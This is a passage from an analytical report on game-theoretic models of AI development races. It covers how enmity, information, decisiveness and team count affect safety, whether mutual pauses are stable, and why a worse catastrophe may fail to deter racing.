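| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 4 | 88% | 87% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what µ is for real AI development. If µ were 2 instead of 1, the risks at e = 1 would fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. The more informative result is that, up to e = 1, risk rises with enmity whatever the teams know, and the teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm.

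### When the teams prefer doom to defeat

The formulas for no information and private information still hold when e is above 1, because their derivation doesn't assume that doom is worse than defeat. Each team gains more by denying its rival victory, so safety keeps falling as e rises.

The public formula breaks down. With e = 2 and a lead of 0.2, it would put the leader's safety at 0.1 and the second team's at −0.1, but no team can take fewer than zero precautions. The second team has already dropped all of them when e reaches 1. The leader only has to stay just ahead of a rival with no precautions, so it can keep a safety of almost Δ however much that rival hates it. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the risk stays at two thirds. (Using the formula anyway would give 83% at e = 2.)

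In this example, high enmity (e) reverses the finding that ignorance is safest. Two teams that know nothing are more dangerous than two that know everything once e passes 1.5, and more dangerous than two that know only their own capability once e passes 3. With five teams, knowing everything becomes safer than knowing nothing when e is just 1.2.

The 67% is not very reassuring. When e is above 1, the second team would prefer a certain disaster to the leader's success. The risk stops rising only because the second team in the model can cause a disaster only by winning, whereas a real country in its position could sabotage or attack the leader.

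Teams that prefer doom to defeat may still want a safer race, because they might win it. Two evenly matched teams with the same safety each expect a payoff of s(1 − e/2). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same kind of expected payoff in a version of the model about sharing the winner's profits. When e is below 2, the teams' expected payoff rises with safety. At e = 1.5 with no information, for example, the teams end up with a safety of one third and a payoff of 0.08 each, while a binding agreement on full safety would give them 0.25 each. At e = 2 they are indifferent between certain doom and a fair, perfectly safe race, and above 2 they both prefer doom. A government could therefore sincerely rank its rival's victory below doom and still have good reason to sign a safety agreement, provided the agreement left it a fair chance of winning.

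### Laggards who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a team known to be behind can win by being reckless. It can't do so in the earlier race, because the leader always keeps just ahead of it. In the 2022 model, two states compete over a dangerous military technology, and each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period, a state can try to use the technology or wait, and it may move up a level in the meantime. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. Below that, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail, in which case the race goes on. A state at level 2 can also use a less powerful version of the technology, which it understands better, with a much lower risk of disaster.

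In Stafford and colleagues' model, winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. They assume that e is below 1, which they call "an important scope condition".

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt with level-1 technology has a 30% chance of ending the race. If the state making the attempt is at level 1, that is a 10% chance of victory and a 20% chance of disaster. If the state is at level 2, it is a 28% chance of victory and a 2% chance of disaster.

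- *Two states tied at level 2.* If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. An attempt removes that prospect 30% of the time, which is worth 0.15e, and its risk of disaster costs 0.02. The attempt is worthwhile if e is above about 0.13.
- *A laggard at level 1.* Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. An attempt removes that prospect 30% of the time, which is worth 0.3e, and its risk of disaster costs 0.2. The attempt is worthwhile if e is above about 0.67.

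If enmity is between 0.13 and 0.67, as it is for A and B, the laggard does nothing until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is higher, the laggard makes its attempt while still behind, at a 20% risk of disaster. The risk would be only 2% if it had caught up, so a close race is safer in this case.

Stafford and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck may not dare to cheat, and those who are far behind give up. But runners who are only a little behind know they could win by cutting a corner.

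At e = 1, a laggard facing certain defeat would make any attempt that had some chance of winning. At values above 1, which Stafford and colleagues do not study, it would even make an attempt that could cause a disaster but could not win.

Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example, with e = 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can at every stage if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20%, the leader can too. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies. They may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement in its safety is a gain.

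Sharing safety research between moderate rivals is therefore riskier than it looks, but this result depends on the states knowing the danger fairly accurately. AI companies disagree widely about the danger, and one that thinks it is 1% won't change its plans when safety research lowers the actual danger from 21% to 16%.

### Races that luck can decide

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In the two-state model that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, and the results approach those of Armstrong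 and colleagues' model.

When m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so it stays careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily on the project and kept its results secret. Uncertainty about AI has probably also shrunk since 2013, because companies now have a better idea of what they can get from more chips and data. If so, the race has become more decisive, and more dangerous at the same level of enmity.

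Whether states should know each other's capabilities also depends on m. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability have less reason to compete, while two that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In one example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

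Emery-Xu and colleagues also stop at e = 1. The next table, again this report's own calculation, extends their model to e = 2 for µ = 1 and a decisiveness of 5.

| Enmity (e) | No information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 52% |
| 2 | 66% | 76% |

When luck also affects who wins the race, the risk under public information keeps rising past e = 1. A trailing state that might still win takes some precautions at that point, so it can drop more of them as its enmity increases. Ignorance is still safer than public information at e = 2, and the ranking reverses only at an enmity between 3 and 4, rather than at 1.5 as in the original model. The reversal therefore doesn't require the original assumption that the better score always wins, but the level of enmity at which it happens depends heavily on that assumption.

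In the races described so far, only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, and find that this makes both states less careful. Each state's precautions protect it less, because the danger also depends on what its rival does. A state whose enmity is above 1 would also have a reason to be careless even when it was sure to lose, because it would want its rival's victory to end in disaster.

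Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disaster more than autocracies do. They also find that a state chooses less safety when its rival is careless than when its rival is careful. An American government that considered doom far worse than defeat might therefore still cut corners on safety because it thought the Chinese government did not share that view.

The historical evidence for the effects of information is thin. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of private information making a race worse. But the Americans were confident that they were far behind, and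 according to the same model, a state that knows this should compete less. The example is also about how many missiles were built, rather than how safely.

### More teams, and more time to react

Higher enmity never makes the race safer in any of these three models. This is partly because enmity is defined as the extra value of winning, and winning is the only reason to cut corners. The idea that competition leads to too little safety is now common in economics, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts it among the "familiar mechanisms". The models can't show how much a given increase in enmity matters. For two teams that know nothing, raising enmity from 1/3 to 1/2 has no effect on safety, while raising it from 1/2 to 1 takes them from no risk to a 50% risk.

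Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information and from 42% to 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 6, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. Even so, the researchers think merging teams is usually the better policy.

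Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry as a whole puts more of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. When the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Since these firms don't hate each other or prefer doom to defeat, lowering enmity would not be enough to make a crowded race safe.

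There is some evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen it.

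The opponent's last move had a fairly strong effect, but being behind had a weak one that depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that laggards are reckless. Because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment also didn't test whether people would gamble with a disaster that ruined everyone.

The advice to keep teams ignorant is the least reliable result. It depends on enmity and luck, and on the teams choosing only once. But AI companies can watch each other and change their plans, and secrecy makes it harder for them to respond to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that two firms have more trouble holding back together if each can hide its latest systems, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before the other notices.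 However, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calls transparency "double-edged", since a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

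## Whether a mutual pause can hold when losing is feared more than doom

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race can't stop, but real companies and governments could agree to pause. A player that would rather see doom than its rival's victory might still keep to a mutual pause, because neither can happen while the pause lasts. But it must trust its rival far more than other players must, and if the pause only slows the race, such a player will usually do better by breaking the agreement.

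### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI can't be restrained as nuclear weapons have been, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. With AGI, Ash wrote, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that has paused would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an AGI that worked. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

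*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 reply to Ash on the forum LessWrong, describes the race as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. Katzke and Futerman had reached the same conclusion in 2024 under the name "trust dilemma". *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, because going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish racer. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) still starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the two end up sabotaging each other.

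Either description could be right, depending on the numbers, as RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, it becomes the favorite. If either country accelerates, both face the same expected harm from risks such as war or loss of control.

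Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. This gain is worth a quarter of the 60-point difference, or 15 points. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 15, they are in a stag hunt, and both could settle on the baseline pace.

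Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the risks and rewards. In reality, one government might put the cost at 10 and the other at 30. The second would be willing to hold back if the first did, but the first would accelerate anyway.

### Why fear of losing doesn't change the game

In the LessWrong post, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so it is worth 0. A player that races while its rival pauses is sure to come first, and its AI causes doom with probability p. With W for the value of winning and D for the value of doom, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W + pD. Breaking a pause is a mistake when this is less than 0, which happens when

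p > W / (W − D).

Above this threshold the race is a stag hunt. For players A and B, who have W = 10 and D = −50, the threshold is one sixth. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The value of defeat, L, doesn't appear in the formula. A player that breaks a pause races alone, so it isn't in danger of losing, and a player that keeps the pause doesn't lose as long as the other side does the same. A government could therefore consider its rival's victory far worse than extinction and still have no reason to break the pause first.

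The post compares the situation to the fear among physicists building the atomic bomb that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that this was very unlikely. If it had been likely enough, neither side would have wanted to test a bomb that the other wasn't building, however much it feared losing the war.

The result depends more on W than on L, and W may be very large. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If such a leader valued winning at 200 and doom at −100, the threshold would be two thirds. A leader who expected to die during the pause might also value it at less than 0.

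At a very low p, two players might both prefer a race to a pause if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. With W = 10, L = −2 and D = −100, a fair race is worth more than a pause whenever p is below about 4%. The game is then a deadlock, and more trust would not lead to a pause.

The post argues that the heads of the leading AI companies take doom seriously enough for a pause to be possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it isn't zero. A 10% chance is above the threshold for anyone who thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But this shows only that a pause could be stable once everyone trusted it, and in a stag hunt, mutual racing is stable too.

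### How much trust a pause requires

A player deciding whether to pause has to guess the probability, q, that its rival will pause. Racing is better than pausing if the rival races, and worse if the rival pauses.

- If the rival races, racing gives the player an even chance of coming first instead of certain defeat. This gains it G = (1 − p)(W − L)/2. The risk of doom is p either way, so it cancels out.
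- If the rival pauses, racing replaces a pause worth 0 with a gamble worth less than 0. This costs the player H = −[(1 − p)W + pD].

Pausing is better when qH is greater than (1 − q)G. The lowest probability at which this is true is the *required confidence*,

q* = G / (G + H).

Unlike the threshold for a stag hunt, q* depends on L, because a player that pauses while its rival races will probably lose. The table gives q* for W = 10 and D = −100, with enmity on the earlier scale, where 1 means defeat is as bad as doom.

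| Value of defeat (L) | Enmity | q* if p = 10% | q* if p = 30% | q* if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.18 | 90% | 23% | 10% |
| −100 | 1.0 | 98% | 63% | 38% |
| −200 | 1.9 | 99% | 76% | 54% |
| −1000 | 9.2 | 99.8% | 94% | 85% |

When p is 30%, a player that mildly fears defeat will pause even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. A player that considers defeat ten times as bad as doom will pause only if it is at least 94% sure that its rival will too. Both players want the pause to succeed, and neither would break it if it were certain that the other would keep it.

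The required trust, q*, rises smoothly as enmity passes 1. A player that thinks defeat slightly worse than doom needs only slightly more trust than one that thinks it slightly better. How strongly a government fears defeat therefore matters more for keeping a pause than whether it prefers doom.

The first column shows the risk of relying on the stag hunt threshold. With these values the threshold is about 9%, so the race is already a stag hunt when p is 10%. But breaking a pause that the rival keeps is then only slightly worse than keeping it, so even the least fearful player in the table needs to be 90% sure that its rival will keep the pause. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to argue against racing are an extreme case of this. In their revised table, a country loses nothing by breaking a pause, so it would have to be completely certain that its rival will keep the pause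 even to be indifferent.

A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats pausing and racing as equally likely, will pause only if q* is below 50%. If it considers defeat as bad as doom, this requires p to be above one third, however terrible it thinks both are. With the values in the table, p has to be above 39%. Ash was therefore wrong that a pause can't be stable at a lower risk, but had a point about what a frightened and suspicious government would do.

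### When higher stakes make trust harder

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that verification could be "far from perfect", because the better mutual restraint is than a mutual race, the less confident each country needs to be that the other will cooperate. They think mutual restraint is enormously better. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so.

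But the effect depends on why the gap is wide. In the table above, with p at 30%, a mutual race is worth −30 when defeat is worth −10, and about −377 when defeat is worth −1000. This change widens the gap between a pause and a race more than twelvefold, but it also raises q* from 23% to 94%. A wider gap makes trust easier if racing has become more dangerous for everyone, but harder if only losing the race has become worse.

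Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with survival would see total defeat and human extinction as equally bad, so in their argument the two dangers grow together. In that case q* falls as the stakes rise, but not to zero. If p is 30%, q* falls toward 54% but never below it, even if doom and defeat are both a million times as bad as winning is good.

One of their own examples requires much more trust than 11%. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system because 10% is the lower risk. It is already 80% confident that China will hold back, but it would need to be more than 90% confident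 to hold back itself.

They would answer that 10% is too low, because an American project would face other dangers besides loss of control. China might attack it, and whoever ran it might use it to seize power at home. If each of these three dangers had a 20% chance of ruining the attempt, racing would fail about 49% of the time, and the confidence needed would drop to 51%. This reply is good but incomplete, because a leader who expects to seize power won't count that as a danger.

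They also suggest that two rational governments could trust each other because each knows that the other has no reason to cheat. That works if both are sure of each other's values. But suppose one country has an L of −10 and the other an L of −1000, with p at 30%. Even if the second is 90% sure of the first, it will race. The first might be willing to pause, but it will race too if it suspects that the second is too frightened to pause, so one very frightened country is enough to break a pause that both want.

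### When a second racer makes doom more likely

The calculation so far treats p as the same whether one player races or both do. If the loser's AI can also escape control, or if competition leads both sides to cut corners, a second racer adds to the danger. A player might then prefer to pause even when it is sure its rival is racing.

Suppose winning is worth W = 10, losing L = −10 and doom D = −100, and a single racer brings a 30% chance of doom. Pausing alone is worth −37, so joining the race is worse if it raises the chance of doom above 37%. If losing is worth −50 instead, that threshold rises to about 56%. A small country with a modest fear of defeat might sensibly stay out of a dangerous race between larger ones.

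A player that considers defeat at least as bad as doom will never choose to pause alone. If L is −100, the same as doom, joining the race is better unless it makes doom certain. If L is −200, joining is better even if doom is certain, because doom is worth −100 and pausing alone is worth −170. So once enmity is above 1, a government may accept a mutual pause, but it will not pause alone, however strong the evidence that a two-sided race is dangerous.

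Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that restraint by one side would make its rival less likely to race. Even if they are right, a government with such high enmity could risk restraint only if doing so raised q, the probability that its rival also holds back, above its q*, which is 76% for the player with an L of −200.

### A pause that only slows the race

In the LessWrong post, nobody wins if both sides pause. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a pause means that both states stop to make their AI as safe as possible. One of them still wins afterwards, so pausing removes the risk of doom but not the risk of defeat.

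A state in the model gets 1 for a safe victory, something between 0 and 1 for a safe defeat, and a loss of any size for a catastrophe. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, measured by σ (sigma). A small advantage nearly guarantees victory when σ is low, but luck matters more when it is high.

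The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are in capability.

- *Preemption.* Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears the added risk of catastrophe. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- *Trust.* Each will pause if the other does, and race if the other does.
- *Safe Harmony.* Each will pause whatever the other does.
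- *Subversion.* The leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion can happen because the leader gives up less than the laggard by being cautious. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%. If losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the laggard races and the leader still prefers to pause.

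The thresholds for pausing are fairly low if the two states are equally capable, losing is worth 0 and σ is 0.1. A mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state will pause even if its rival races. If σ is 0.2, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to change who wins.

The table helps explain these thresholds by showing how racing changes the chances of defeat and doom for two equally capable states. The last column restates the thresholds as levels of enmity.

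| Situation | Chance of defeat if the state pauses → races | Chance of doom if the state pauses → races | Pausing is better if enmity is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1, rival pauses | 50% → 18% | 0% → 12% | 0.39 |
| σ = 0.1, rival races | 69% → 43% | 12% → 15% | 0.10 |
| σ = 0.2, rival pauses | 50% → 32% | 0% → 10% | 0.57 |
| σ = 0.2, rival races | 58% → 43% | 10% → 15% | 0.32 |

In the first row, a state that breaks the pause lowers its chance of defeat by 32 percentage points and raises the chance of doom by 12. It gains by breaking the pause unless it considers doom more than about two and a half times as bad as defeat, with both measured relative to winning.

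Roussel and colleagues leave out players who rank defeat below doom, because their model values a safe defeat at 0 or more and a catastrophe at 0 or less. Their formula can be extended to include such players. In both rows where the rival pauses, racing lowers the chance of defeat by more than it raises the chance of doom, so a player that considers defeat at least as bad as doom will break the pause. If the players aren't equally capable, the weaker one gains even more by breaking it. No mutual pause between two such players is therefore stable when σ is 0.1 or 0.2.

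The pause could hold if luck played a larger role in the race. If racing gave a state less than about a 59% chance of beating a rival that had paused, it would raise the risk of doom by more than it lowered the risk of defeat. Two states that considered defeat only slightly worse than doom could then keep to the pause. But a state with a large store of chips and a nearly finished system would probably expect better odds than that.

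Fear of losing has a similar effect in Abraham and colleagues' model, where somebody builds AGI even if both countries keep to the baseline pace. They assume that coming second always has some value, since the second country can eventually use the technology too. If coming second were worth −500 instead of 40, because the loser expects to be conquered, a country would gain 150 instead of 15 by accelerating alone. The shared harm would then have to be ten times as high before a slower race was stable. The fear turns this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, although it didn't change the type of game in the LessWrong post.

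### Is the fear of doom rising fast enough?

Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and the founding of government safety institutes. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a June 2026 summary of their paper by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they say the major powers still don't seem to have crossed the threshold for a stable pause.

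This evidence is only about doom, but whether a slower race is stable depends on how bad doom seems compared with defeat. The same advances that make AI look more dangerous also make a rival's AI look more powerful. If a government doubles its estimates of how bad doom and defeat would be, relative to the value of winning, its enmity hardly falls. Some of the political evidence is also dated. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

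### Can the players respond before it is too late?

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once. If rivals can respond to each other, a threat to resume racing might keep both sides slow, even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues study whether a mutual pause can hold in a version of their model with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. Both agree to keep to the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This threat deters cheating if AGI is far enough away, because a cheater would give up many rounds of peaceful returns. If AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, the cheater may win before the punishment begins.

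If coming second is worth 40, as in the earlier example, and the shared cost is 5, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in a round without AGI, each country gets 2 if both are slow and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 3. The agreement then holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 36%. If coming second is worth −500, the limit is about 9%. A country that dreads defeat might therefore keep to an agreement while AGI seems distant, but abandon it earlier than its rival expects.

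Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about slowing down without stopping for good. In their model of two firms, safety research advances at a steady pace. A leader that gets too far ahead of it can wait for safety to catch up, while a firm that has fallen behind keeps going until it draws level. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they might race or hold back, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain.

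But the firms in this model have no reason to prefer disaster to defeat. A firm that falls behind earns less, but its profit never drops below zero, while a disaster ends all profits for both firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China. That seems reasonable if the countries are mainly competing for wealth, but much less so if either expects to lose its independence if defeated.

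### Can a pause end the race?

A permanent ban on superintelligence would be similar to the pause in the LessWrong post, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could maintain it forever. Better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, even if governments restrict the most advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about sabotage, which might hold back the largest data centers for a while but wouldn't stop progress in algorithms or in training AI across many smaller sites.

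A player considering a pause should therefore ask what happens if it breaks down. Suppose p is 30% now, but safety research during the pause would eliminate the risk of doom. If the pause then collapsed, each side would have an even chance of winning a safe race. With W = 10 and D = −100 as before, racing alone today is worth −23. The table shows how likely a collapse could be before a player would rather break the pause immediately, even if certain that its rival would keep it for now.

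| Value of defeat (L) | Value of a safe race later | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 100% |
| −100 | −45 | 51% |
| −200 | −95 | 24% |
| −1000 | −495 | 5% |

A player that only mildly fears defeat will accept a pause that is sure to end, because the added time makes the race safe. A player that considers defeat twice as bad as doom needs the pause to have at least a 76% chance of lasting. Even a 10% chance of collapse raises the confidence this player needs in its rival today from 76% to 84%.

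The safety research is unwelcome to the player in the last row. A fair race with a 30% risk of doom is worth about −377 to it, compared with −495 for one with no such risk, because doom prevents the rival from winning. Telling such a government that a pause would allow time to make AI safe gives it no reason to sign. It might still agree to a pause that it expected to last, or to one that settled in advance how the two sides would share control of the technology afterward.

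## Whether a worse catastrophe deters racing

If an AI disaster would ruin everyone, it seems that a bad enough one should stop everyone from racing. In 1942, Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans. He later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) pairs this memory with one from Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star.

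Compton eventually set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued because the physicists calculated a slightly lower risk. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk that precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, for example, the designers were wrong about one ingredient, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

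Compton's first reaction also depended on whether the Germans would explode a bomb of their own, which he couldn't know. If they were going to, and their bomb was just as dangerous, giving up the American one would not have saved the oceans.

### A cost that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2025, revised 2026) models whether a worse catastrophe deters an AI race. Two players, A and B, can each invest I to try to deploy a powerful AI first. With probability π, the AI is safe, and the leader takes a prize, V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, with probability p = 1 − π, both suffer doom, a loss of size |D|, which is 50 for each player.

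A player comparing the two positions finds that

- leading is worth πV − (1 − π)|D| − I, and
- following is worth −(1 − π)|D|.

The cost of doom is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the player subtracts one from the other. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, or

V > I/π.

Now suppose the player asks whether deploying the AI is better than having no AI at all, which is worth 0. Then the cost of doom stays in, and deploying is worth the risk only if

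V > (I + (1 − π)|D|)/π.

The table shows both thresholds when the investment is 1 and the AI has an even chance of being safe.

| Loss from doom | Leading beats following if V is above | Deploying beats having no AI if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 4 and doom is worth −100. Leading is worth −49 and following −50, so each player hurries to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. If doom is worth −1,000 instead, leading is worth −499 and following −500, so a player still gains 1 by leading.

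A worse disaster widens the suicide region without causing more races. Players deploy at the same prize as before, but more of their races are bad for everyone in them.

A more *likely* disaster does deter racing somewhat, because the leader gets the prize only if the AI is safe. If the chance of safety falls from 50% to 10%, the prize has to be worth 10 times the investment, rather than twice, before leading is better than following. That is still a weak deterrent if the investment is some data centers and the prize is dominance over the rest of the world.

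Caring about other people doesn't deter a player from racing either. A player that counted the whole world's losses would replace |D| with a far larger number, but that number would still be the same in both lines. Tan calculates that if each player would lose 10 from doom, a planner acting for both would deploy only for a prize above 22, because it would count both players' losses. But unlike the planner, an altruistic player can't stop the other player from deploying.

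### Why a nuclear first strike is different

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons. Striking is worth the same as leading the AI race, πV − (1 − π)|D| − I. But a country that waits can expect peace, because the threat of retaliation restrains its enemy too, so waiting is worth about 0. A strike therefore makes sense only if V is above (I + (1 − π)|D|)/π, the threshold in the right-hand column of the table.

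The more destructive a war would be, the less sense it makes to start one. If a strike has an even chance of success and risks a loss of 100, the gain from success has to be more than 102 to justify it. If the enemy's weapons are well hidden and the chance of success is only 5%, the gain has to be more than 1,920.

The two formulas differ only in what happens to a player that waits. If a government were certain its enemy was about to strike, it couldn't expect peace by waiting, and striking first might be its only chance of survival. A more destructive war would then make it more eager to attack.

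### When fear makes players go faster

In the simplest version of the model, both players' AIs are equally safe. Tan then considers a player that thinks its own would be safer. Suppose a company gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. The advantage of leading over following becomes

πV − I + |D| × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety),

where π is the company's estimate for its own AI. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If doom costs 10, the premium is 1, which exactly covers the investment, so the company would deploy its AI for any prize worth more than nothing. If doom costs 100, the premium is 10, and the company would deploy even if winning were a burden that cost it up to 18. The people most afraid of disaster may therefore race hardest, if they trust only themselves.

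Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to the AI that OpenAI and Google were building. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as "a middle way" between building recklessly and leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic would build AI carefully and succeed commercially, which would lead other companies to compete on safety.

A company that believes its AI is safer than its rival's may be right, but two rivals can't both be right about this. If each gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and the other's 40%, at least one of them is wrong, yet both have a reason to hurry. Hurrying may also remove the advantage. A company that skips enough tests to lower its own chance to 40% is no safer than its rival and has lost that reason to hurry.

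Tan connects this to what Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the person who takes it is often the one who most overestimates its benefits. If ten companies had equally safe AI and each made an honest mistake in judging how safe its own was, the company that most overestimated its AI's safety would be the most willing to deploy.

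The premium can also be negative. If doom meant a loss of 100, a company that gave itself a 40% chance of deploying safely and its rival a 50% chance would need a prize of 27.5 before it deployed, compared with 2.5 if the two were equally safe. So a worse disaster restrains a company that trusts its rival more than itself, but few racers seem to have that much trust in their rivals.

### If the rival might not deploy

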